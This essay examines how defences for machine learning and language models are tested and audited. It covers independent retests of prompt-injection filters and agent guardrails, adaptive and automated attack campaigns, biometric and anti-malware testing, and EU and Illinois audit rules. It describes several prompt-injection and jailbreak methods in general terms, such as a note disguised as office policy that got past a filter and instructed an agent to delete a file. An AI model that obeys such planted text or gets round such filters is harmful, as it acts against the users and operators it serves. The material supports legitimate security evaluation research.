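According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training and certified defences for images have continued to withstand adaptive tests. Certified defences come with a proof that no alteration below a set size can change the label. Both approaches have serious limits. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and protects poorly against kinds of alteration it was not trained on. The proofs typically cover such small changes that an image can be altered beyond the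 proven limit without people noticing.

For language models, the defences that have worked best do not rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attack campaigns of 500 rounds in which every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance is probably below 0.02%, because a higher one would have produced a leak at least 95% of the time. This estimate does not cover new kinds of attack.

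*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) retested Progent, a program that checks each of an AI agent's proposed actions against a set of rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent, 4.2% with it, and 2.6% when the testers adapted their attack to it. Progent's own authors had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks, so the outside results agreed with theirs.

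The evidence for Progent is still limited. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with one weak model and one handwritten attack, and the agent completed 27% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 45% without it. The adaptive attack also did worse than the ordinary one, which is suspicious. Tramèr and colleagues treat even similar results from the two as a warning that the adaptive attack does not suit the defence, and Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been weak. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this type of defence, so they had a reason to hope that Progent would withstand the attack.

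### Why the figures change

Much of the gap appears even when the same people run both tests. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they tried fixed and adaptive attacks on two simple defences, and the tests by Zhan and colleagues and in *BrowseSafe++* show the same pattern.

The retest of Ensemble Diversity is especially informative because Tramèr and colleagues started from the authors' own test code. Tripling the size of each step in the attack's search cut accuracy under attack from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for longer cut accuracy to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. Removing the last few points of accuracy required a different attack, which was not available when the authors published. The authors could have found most of the weakness themselves with a more careful test.

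Independence may still matter, because it may affect how carefully people test. Developers who see a good result have little reason to keep attacking their defence, while outsiders have more reason to continue because they have not yet found anything to publish. In the Ensemble Diversity paper, the defence appeared to beat the best adversarially trained model, which Tramèr and colleagues considered unlikely. The paper does not comment on this result, but a suspicious outsider might have checked it. If a lack of independence causes weak testing, treating effort as a rival explanation understates the value of independence.

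Evaluators also differ in skill. Carlini took part in the retests of 2017, 2018 and 2020 and in the one by Nasr and colleagues. These results show what a few leading specialists can find, and an ordinary outside laboratory might find much less.

Later knowledge explains some of the gap, but how much varies between studies. Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues used mostly well-known tools, which the researchers who proposed those 13 defences could also have used. For language models, Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and revise attacks, which was not possible for authors working in 2024. With that tool, the median successful search on Gemini took only 14 tries against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard.

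The five large retests covered 10, 9, 13, 12 and 8 defences, and 50 of the 52 results were worse than the original claim or showed that attackers could bypass the defence. These results can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general, because researchers tend to attack what they expect to break and may not publish attacks that fail. The 2018 study is least affected by this bias because it took all nine eligible defences from one conference. Seven of them failed. If we treat the nine as a random sample of similar defences at the time, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

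Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their attack would have failed in most test cases. The group includes CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. Five of the paper's authors had helped design CaMeL. The technical reason for the omission is sound, and the researchers point out that such defences suit only some tasks. But they also suggest testing these defences on cases where untrusted text can influence the plan, which a neutral evaluator could have done.

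The testers were not fully independent of the other defences either. One had helped to develop StruQ, and another had published a guide to Prompt Sandwiching. Several worked for Google, which sells Model Armor. They still broke all three defences, so testers with a connection to the developer are not always lenient. Other testers worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that sell language models could gain if customers distrust add-on protection from other firms, though the study also found weaknesses in models from Google and OpenAI.

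Researchers who break a defence gain a publication, so it also matters whether the defence's authors accept the result. Tramèr and colleagues offered to share their code or altered inputs with the teams that built the 13 defences. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked, which is good evidence that those breaks were real.

### A study that would isolate independence

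Nobody seems to have run an experiment that changes only who tests a machine learning defence. In such an experiment, forty research teams could each submit an unpublished defence. Each team would then attack its own defence and one other, chosen by lot, with the same amount of time, computing power, attack tools and payment for each success. The organisers would compare how often developers and outsiders break the same defence. Since every team plays both roles, differences in skill should roughly cancel out.

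Developers would start out knowing their own design better than outside testers, who would need the code and paid time to study it. A specialist team should then attack all 40 defences to find out which of the earlier passes were wrong. The organisers would have to publish every result, including those for defences that withstood attack.

A second round should let teams decide when to stop. If developers find as many weaknesses as outsiders when the hours are fixed, but stop sooner when they can choose, requiring a minimum amount of testing would provide much of the benefit of an outside evaluator. If developers find fewer weaknesses even with equal hours, someone else needs to do the testing.

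### Partial substitutes for an outside evaluator

Authors can give up some decisions about testing without hiring an evaluator, most simply by using a standard set of attacks. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on image classifiers and has no settings for the user to adjust. They tested more than 50 published models and, for all but one, measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so models face the same attacks on the same data.

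A standard suite of attacks would probably have caught a badly chosen setting like the one in the Ensemble Diversity test. But once the suite is public, its attacks are fixed, and authors can adjust a defence until it passes. They also still decide which version to submit and whether to try other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have broken all 13 defences they studied, and concluded that people must adapt attacks to each defence. Language models have no equally reliable suite.

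An open competition brings in people with different ideas and lets them, rather than the author, choose the attacks. But an author who organises the competition still chooses the tasks, prizes and closing date. The rules also affect what participants look for. Nasr and colleagues gave higher scores to shorter texts, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked. A competition meant to find as many different weaknesses as possible might reward new methods instead.

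A bounty pays anyone who breaks a defence within stated terms, and it can stay open for years. The author normally sets the prize and the scope, and may be able to keep successful attacks secret. How much an unclaimed bounty shows about a defence depends on how much effort attackers put into breaking it. If breaking a defence takes a specialist 200 hours and the prize is $5,000, the specialist would earn $25 an hour with no guarantee of success. Few would try, so the lack of winners would be weak evidence that the defence is secure.

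Automated attackers are cheaper than people, and they do not get tired or protect a colleague's reputation. They could also give authors some of the attacking skill those authors lack. But the author still chooses the attacking model, the number of tries and how the program scores success, and a poor scoring rule can count failed attacks as successes. In the April 2026 campaigns, the strongest defences that relied on the model lasted 247 to 277 rounds before failing, so an author who stopped at 200 would have reported that they held.

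*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that stronger attacking models lowered the measured resistance of the models under attack. A robustness figure can therefore go out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the defence has not changed. The researchers also had trouble comparing their results with earlier adaptive attacks, because few had code that others could run. On the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used, a publicly available attack succeeded in two and the researchers' own attack in six, with at most 25 tries each. An author who ran only the public attack could truthfully report a success rate of 2.5%, although the researchers' attack reached 7.5%.

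## Outside testing and audit rules that already apply to machine learning

Companies that sell face and fingerprint recognition already send their machine learning systems to accredited laboratories for testing. These tests come closer than any other outside tests now in use to testing a machine learning defence, because the laboratory tries to fool the system and reports how often its attempts succeed. Other rules for outside evaluators, including most of the new laws on AI, deal mainly with a company's documents and procedures.

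### Fake faces and fingerprints

In a **presentation attack**, someone shows a camera or sensor a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a silicone finger. Many products include a detector, often a machine learning model, meant to distinguish fakes from living people. The current edition of the standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out how to test these detectors and report the results.

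Testers use three main error rates:

- **APCER** is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as real.
- **BPCER** is the share of real people that the detector rejects as fakes.
- **IAPAR** is the share of fakes that get through the whole system, which means that they pass the detector and also match the person the attacker is imitating.

Suppose a laboratory presents 100 fakes to a detector, which accepts ten of them, and six of those ten also match the enrolled user. The APCER is 10% and the IAPAR is 6%. If the detector also rejects four of 200 real users, the BPCER is 2%. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's glossary, explains that APCER and BPCER move in opposite directions, so neither is very informative alone. A detector that rejected everybody would have an APCER of 0% but a BPCER of 100%. The language model defence PIGuard had the same trade-off.

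Averages can also mislead. If a laboratory tries eight kinds of fake equally often, and one works half the time while the others never work, the average success rate is about 6%, but an attacker would use the kind that works. The standard therefore has a measure called APCER "at the given attack potential", listed among the terms on nlfnorm.cz. It is the success rate of the most successful kind of fake within a given attacker's reach, which is 50% in this example.

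ISO/IEC 30107-3 has no levels and no pass mark. VU Security complains that vendors and even public tenders refer to its "levels", which belong to iBeta, an American testing laboratory. A vendor that advertises a Level 2 pass is therefore citing a scale that the laboratory wrote itself. In 2025 iBeta added a third level for sophisticated, targeted attacks, starting with faces, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*.

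The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, sets pass marks. In 2021 it introduced a maximum impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) of 15% for Level 1 and 7% for Level 2, according to the change log in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023). It has since reorganised these levels. Separately, it grades the fakes used in testing by how hard they are to make. Level A includes easy ones, such as a printed photograph, and level B includes those that take more time and skill, such as a paper mask. Later in 2021, FIDO raised the number of level B kinds that a laboratory must try from six to eight.

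Even the stricter pass mark leaves a determined attacker a fair chance. If each try has an independent 7% chance of success and a phone allows five tries, the chance of getting in at least once is

1 − 0.93⁵ = 0.304, or about 30%.

At 15% per try, it is about 56%. In practice the tries are probably not independent, because a fake that fails once will often fail again.

Vendors hire and pay the laboratories, but FIDO or Android certifies the product. The vendor must apply to the certifier directly, and the certifier considers the laboratory's report before deciding, according to Idiap's *Information About Evaluations* (2025), a guide from an accredited laboratory in Switzerland. This arrangement resembles Common Criteria, except that the certifier is an association of technology companies or the owner of a phone platform instead of a government. Google, which runs Android, at least has its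 own reason to want phones that are hard to break into.

The laboratory's tests also have a limited scope. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the camera or sensor, not the security of the whole system, so it leaves out an attacker who feeds a faked video straight into the software. The list of fakes can also go out of date. The change log in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) shows that FIDO added deepfake videos to levels A and B only in August 2023, so products certified earlier did not have to be tested against them. But FIDO, not the vendor, decides when to add an attack, and every later applicant has to withstand it. In machine learning, the researchers who propose a defence usually decide for themselves when to add an attack to its tests.

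### Anti-malware tests and the NSS Labs dispute

Companies that test anti-malware software often do so without being hired by the vendors. They obtain several competing products, many of which use machine learning to recognise malicious files, run the same attacks against each and publish the results. A vendor cannot choose a favourable evaluator for these tests, but it may try to stop them.

In February 2017, CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs, an American testing company, from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's product. The court refused, and NSS Labs published the results. Sophos' *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better* (2017) reports that another vendor, Cylance, also objected to the practices of independent testers that month. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both vendors and testers,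 responded that testers had a right to check vendors' claims.

In 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO. It accused them of conspiring to shut out testers who did not follow AMTSO's new standard, and objected to licence terms that barred customers from having a product tested without the vendor's permission. In 2019 NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike and withdrew its disputed results for CrowdStrike's product, conceding that the test had been incomplete and the product wrongly configured. The rest of the case ended without a trial, and NSS Labs closed in 2020.

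A vendor can spot a badly configured test faster than anyone else, and the withdrawn results suggest that CrowdStrike did. But a vendor that can forbid tests will also forbid good ones.

AMTSO chose to let vendors take part in tests but require disclosure. Its members approved a draft standard in May 2017, with 35 organisations present, according to Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. The version from AMTSO (2019) is a protocol that anyone who tests or rates vendors' products can follow. Elastic, a security vendor, said that vendors might influence a test by paying for it or by advising the tester on how to use the product, and recommended that vendors and testers both disclose such dealings. In its principles for third-party testing, Sophos asks that each report list the vendors that could take part, those that did and those that declined.

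AMTSO also aims to list every significant test publicly, including future ones, and marks those that follow its standard. Listing tests in advance makes bad results harder to hide. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 do little to prevent such hiding. The AMTSO standard's weakness is that testers and vendors control it. AMTSO argues that having both on its board prevents abuse of power, but the customers who rely on the results have no seats.

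### Notified bodies and self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or border control. The Act requires these systems to be suitably robust, and it requires their developers, which it calls providers, to defend them against adversarial examples and data poisoning where appropriate.

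For some systems, an outside organisation called a **notified body** must assess whether the provider has met the requirements. The European Commission's official text of *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the organisation nor its assessors may help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that could conflict with their independence. These rules are stricter than those of the Common Criteria, which bar only the individual who advised on a product from evaluating it.

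Under *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider still "may choose any of the notified bodies". The exception is systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, which a public authority assesses instead.

Most kinds of high-risk system do not need a notified body. In seven of the eight sensitive areas the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system. It then declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies, according to *Annex VI*, as reproduced by the software consultancy INNOQ. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore test and approve its own defences, whereas under EUCC a vendor can never assess its own product.

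In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may still assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has formally recognised for this purpose. If suitable standards do not exist, the provider must go to a notified body. AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, follows that product's own approval procedure, which often involves a notified body.

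These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in writing standards and in setting up assessment at national level. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the eight listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. If the others are still missing when the rules take effect, more makers of biometric systems will need a notified body, but those bodies will have fewer standards to assess the systems against.

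Each EU country has a notifying authority that approves and monitors its notified bodies. Under the Act, as reproduced by the Swedish consultancy Springflod, these authorities may not sell consultancy either, and the officials who assess a notified body may not decide whether to approve it. The European Commission investigates when there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence (Article 37, *Challenge to the competence of notified bodies*).

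### The EU code for general-purpose models

Large language models come under a separate part of the AI Act. Their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in a footnote to *Frontier AI Auditing* that the code requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, as long as they can find qualified evaluators. This condition could weaken the requirement considerably, because the developers themselves search for the evaluators. Many developers had signed the code by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

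Brundage and colleagues write that a developer who follows the code gains a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. But according to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards can provide this presumption, and the Commission had not yet requested such standards for these models. If the briefing is right, developers have less to gain from signing the code.

In practice, the developer and the evaluator settle most of the terms themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe private contracts that set an evaluation's scope, the evaluator's access and what the evaluator may publish. Developers and charities provide most of the funding. Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model, so even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer has a reason not to offend it.

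### Audits of a company's procedures

Under other rules, an outsider checks how a company manages AI but does not have to attack its systems. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a company's management of AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the company reviews them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for such bodies, which bars them from selling advice on management systems and normally bars auditors from assessing clients they have advised in the past two years. A certificate shows that an auditor found the company's procedures in order, but it does not measure how often attacks succeed.

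The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further by making audits compulsory. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to audit whether it complies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* contrasts this with the laws in California and New York, which only require developers to describe how they use third parties.

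The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest" or mention consultancy, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer advice. It does not limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor, and no public body has to approve the auditor.

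The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

Within 30 days the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report, so the state would find it hard to check whether a removed passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Penalties are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For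 a covered developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

| Question | EU notified body | ISO/IEC 42006 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the evaluator examine? | Quality management and technical documents, with tests if the provider's own are inadequate | The company's management of AI | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework |
| Who appoints? | Usually the provider | The company | The developer |
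| Who pays? | The provider | The company | The developer, whatever the result |
| What advice is off limits? | Consultancy that could conflict with independence | Consultancy on management systems | None named |
| What access does the evaluator get? | Documents and data; the model itself only as a last resort | Documents, staff and premises | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
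| Who checks the evaluator? | National authority; the Commission in cases of doubt | Accreditation body | Nobody named |
| What becomes public? | Usually the certificate's details, but not the assessment | Whether the certificate is valid, but not the audit report | Summary and redacted report |

The developer or provider normally appoints and pays the auditor in all three, despite evidence from other industries that this can distort results. Illinois publishes the most about each audit but has the weakest oversight of auditors.

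Only the EU procedure provides for the evaluator to test a product, mainly when the provider's own tests fall short. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that a developer complied fully, even if any specialist could break its defences, as long as the developer had followed its framework and described the risks honestly. The audit may still help indirectly, because the framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its safeguards work, and the auditor can check whether those assessments took place as described.

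### Proposals for independent frontier auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine both the company and its systems. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out significant deception. The first level matches the best current practice, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage works for AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain business if the law required audits.

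The testing rules address weaknesses found in authors' own evaluations of machine learning defences. Under these rules, auditors should choose their own methods and measures instead of confirming results from tests the company selected. They should test safeguards under strong attack, check that they are testing the system customers use, and, where possible, register their plans and criteria before seeing results. The company should promise not to train its models on the auditor's test questions.

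They argue that even when an auditor's fee does not depend on the result, the auditor still has a reason to please a company that might hire it again. Insurers, regulators or business customers could pay for audits instead, or an industry-wide levy could fund them. They favour closer study of payment by insurers and regulators but do not yet recommend any model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has good reason to want a strict audit, but some insurers have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, which removes most of that reason.

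They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. It might also assign a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first, like the back-checks in Gujarat. Such a body would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law.

The most serious practical objection is that too few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in outside safety evaluations of the most advanced models. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected that the audits Illinois requires have no standard methods, recognised profession of auditors or agreed rules of evidence. The association's members have an interest in avoiding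 audits, but Brundage and colleagues describe much the same shortage.

Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse because many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Recent employees of a company could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. Limits on income from a single client could also be hard to meet. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as the point at which one client threatens its independence. A firm whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there may be too few frontier developers for every audit firm to have that many. The firm could take on other kinds of work, or the limit could be higher.

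The cost of audits matters most for small developers. Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might abandon a product because they could not manage even a basic audit. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers below a revenue threshold, even those whose models are dangerous. Requiring more audits than qualified people can perform could also encourage quick, poor audits.

Secrecy is harder to resolve, because some of it is legitimate. A full report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and published test questions soon lose their value. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor confirm that it is fair, with arbitration if they disagree about what to leave out. METR, a non-profit evaluator, provided a small precedent when it read the unredacted version of one of Anthropic's risk reports and commented publicly on whether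 the redactions were reasonable.

AI companies' terms of service can forbid the attacks that outside testers without a contract need to try, and researchers worry about losing their accounts or being sued. Anti-malware vendors used licence terms in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for testers who act in good faith and disclose weaknesses responsibly, and they note that companies could promise this in their terms without waiting for a law.

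## Which independence rules carry over to machine learning defences

People who want stricter outside testing of AI often point to industries that already have it. Brundage and colleagues, for example, cite the independence requirements in financial auditing and European aviation certification. Applied to machine learning defences, the argument from precedent runs like this:

1. A test by a defence's own authors is weak evidence that the defence works.
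2. A test by people separate from the authors is stronger evidence.
3. The rules that keep testers separate work for any kind of product.
4. Researchers and companies should therefore adopt those rules for machine learning defences.

### Testing the premises

The large retests strongly support the premise that authors' tests of their own defences are weak evidence. But Nasr and colleagues point out that the people who propose a defence are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. An outside test should therefore add to the authors' own test, not replace it.

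There is less evidence that using separate testers helps. The Gujarat trial with pollution auditors changed several rules at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of separation, and machine learning has no equivalent trial. It is safer to claim only that separate testers provide stronger evidence if they also have the skill, access and time to design their own attacks.

The weakest claim is that the independence rules work for any product. A rule about who employs the tester does not depend on what the product does. But under DO-178C, people check code against requirements that are assumed to be sound, and the automated tests in FIPS 140 compare outputs with known answers. A machine learning defence usually has neither complete requirements nor known answers.

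The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the rules are worth the time and money they require. Aviation authorities accept slow, expensive checks because a crash can kill hundreds of people, but many defences in research papers do not protect anyone yet.

### No complete specification

Patel explains that in Common Criteria functional tests, a vendor lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and key lengths it claims to support, and the evaluator tries them one at a time. A machine learning component learns its behaviour from examples, so the evaluator has no such list to work through. Patel considers it unclear what a security requirement for a classifier should specify.

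A developer could write that a filter "blocks planted instructions", but whether a sentence is a planted instruction depends on who wrote it and why. "Send future invoices to this address" is a normal request when it comes from a supplier, but an attack if a criminal wrote it. Nasr and colleagues got past the Protect AI filter with a note that read like an office policy requiring anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain file. A filter strict enough to stop such notes would also block many legitimate ones.

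Without an answer key, a pass means only that these evaluators, with this budget, did not find an attack that worked.

### Disputes over what counts as success

Someone testing an image classifier can measure an attack's success by counting wrong labels. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that success is much harder to define for language models. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants "harmful" output, which has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. Many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model. A developer could build the same judge into the defence and block everything it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score.

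Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to define than attacks on image classifiers, because there are certain answers a model should never give. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, so it is still hard to tell whether the model has given the answer.

Judges' mistakes can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out the size of the effect. Let *a* be the true attack success rate, *t* the share of successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

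*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of attacks correctly on both. If the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successful on the first model, the measured success rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% on the second model, the measured rate is 46%.

A judge's errors matter even more when a defence is good. Suppose only 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successful attacks (*t*) but also counts 5% of the failed ones as successes (*f*). The measured success rate would be about 6%, and most of the attacks counted as successes would actually have failed.

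The number of tries can change a result even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The study had picked the best of 392 answers to each request for its own method but used a single answer for the older one. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

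1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98, or about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI systems and might benefit from doubts about high attack success rates, but anyone can check this arithmetic. The example also shows that attack designers have a reason to make attacks look strong, just as developers have a reason to make defences look strong. Neither side should define success after seeing the results, so a certifier could set the definition, the number of tries and the method of judging before the test starts.

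Prompt injection is an easier place to begin because, as Rando and colleagues note, the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making the model send an email, so a program can check whether it happened. This check requires a realistic copy of the system, but many studies use simplified simulations because realistic ones are expensive.

### Changing models, limited access and few evaluators

Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so outsiders may not know which version they tested. Developers also patch models against specific reported attacks, so repeating the old test gives better results even if new attacks still work. Patel discusses two ways to certify software that changes weekly. The certifier could approve the process that produces new versions and test a sample of them, or certify a small, stable part and let the rest change. No Common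 Criteria scheme has a workable version of either.

Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that many rigorous audits require more than sending questions and reading answers. Knowing how a defence works can also make an attack more successful. Nasr and colleagues' attack on the defence MELON, run with a Llama model, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking program knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it knew exactly how the defence worked. An evaluator without that knowledge would still have found MELON weak, but might have passed a somewhat stronger defence.

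Strict independence rules have significant drawbacks because skilled evaluators are scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that cooling-off periods, which stop people from moving directly between developers and evaluators, limit careers and could make recruitment harder. Disqualifying the few people able to break a defence may make a test more independent but less likely to find the defence's weaknesses.

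### The rules compared

| Rule | Carries over unchanged | Needs changing | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester is not the author | Separate people and managers | Add a minimum effort and a duty to design new attacks | Relying on a check against written requirements |
| Independence rises with harm | More separation where failure does more damage | Grade each use of the defence | Reliability targets based on random failures |
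| Nobody tests what they advised on | A ban on the individual adviser | Bring in a new evaluator after major repairs | A ban on everyone with ties to the field |
| A certifier reviews the evaluator's work | Review by a separate body | The certifier repeats attacks and tries some of its own | Review of the written report alone |
| Accreditation | Checks on conflicts and confidentiality | Frequent practical exams | A general certificate as proof of skill |
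| Published reports | Version, configuration and scope | Add the effort, the definition of success and abandoned evaluations | A bare pass or fail |
| Attack potential | The easiest successful attack decides | New factors and points | Scores that stay valid for years |

Rules requiring separate people and managers need almost no adaptation, but they give too little guidance on how much work an evaluator should do. An assessor under IEC 61508 may spend only a few days on a system, which is too short to search seriously for attacks. The European standard EN 17640, described in iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), is a precedent for setting effort in advance. It defines the skills evaluators need and estimates the work for each task. Manufacturers can also use it to assess their own products at the EU's "basic" level, so a scheme can reserve outside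 evaluators for products that could do more harm.

Grading by harm works only if someone assesses how the defence will be used, because the same filter could protect an assistant that sorts newsletters or one that pays invoices. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly recommends making evaluation compulsory according to risk and context of use. The reliability targets behind the grades do not carry over, because safety integrity levels assume that dangerous inputs arrive by chance. If a filter misses one text in 10,000, an attacker who finds that text can send it every time.

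The ban on testing one's own advice is hard to apply in practice because an evaluator who breaks a filter has to explain the attack, and the developer will use the explanation to repair the filter. An evaluator who then tests the repair is partly judging their own suggestion. A new evaluator would avoid this and might also notice that the repair stops only the reported attack. A lasting ban on anyone who has worked with a developer would exclude too many experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, limits on selling other services to the same client, and public registers of conflicts of interest.

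Certifiers can do more to check evaluations of machine learning defences than they usually do under Common Criteria. Common Criteria (2022) lets each scheme decide how to confirm that an evaluation was thorough, and one option is for the certifier to redo the evaluator's work. Redoing a successful attack on a filter may only require sending the same text again. Failed attacks are harder to check in any field. Patel notes that when a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a recording shows the connection closing but not the reason. Machine learning tests have an advantage because software can log every text the evaluator tried and every response. The certifier can use this log to see whether the attacks were still improving when the evaluator stopped.

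Accreditation should include a version of the FIPS 140 exam in which laboratories look for planted faults. The accreditation body could give a laboratory several filters, some with hidden weaknesses, and see which ones it breaks. The body would need new filters each time, because laboratories could look up attacks on well-known ones. It would also have to repeat the exam often, because skill with last year's attacks may be a poor guide to skill with this year's.

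Published reports need more detail than a certificate gives. Patel describes a Common Criteria certificate as a single bit of information, even though the laboratory knows which parts it tested thoroughly and which it barely touched. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software library that tests models against attacks, recommends reporting results as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the number of queries. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. A developer who withheld a filter's code could then not get a pass just because the evaluator had found no flaws.

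### A score for the cost of an attack

Of the Common Criteria rules, attack potential best accounts for how results depend on effort, but its scoring needs replacing. Europe has already adapted the scoring for some products. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), for example, treats the number of sample devices the attacker needs as a separate factor. The general scale is out of date for machine learning because it classes hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, though an attacker can now rent that much computing power by the hour.

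Another published scale already covers attacks on AI. Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) rates time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access from 1 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy), then averages the five ratings and rounds the result. Averaging can hide the factor that matters most. An attack that takes months but is easy in every other way gets (1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 2.6, which rounds to 3, the same rating it would get if it took an hour. Adding up points, as Common Criteria does, avoids this. Hub France IA also warns that time ratings go out of date quickly, because an attack that took a day three years ago may take less now.

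The scale below is an illustration for a prompt injection filter. The points and limits are invented, and nobody has tested them.

| Points | Queries to the live system | Computing | Inside access | Skilled human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 100 | Up to $10 | None | Up to 2 hours |
| 2 | Up to 10,000 | Up to $500 | The filter's confidence scores | Up to 20 hours |
| 4 | Up to 1 million | Up to $20,000 | A copy of the filter | Up to 200 hours |
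| 6 | More | More | A copy of the filter and the system around it | More |

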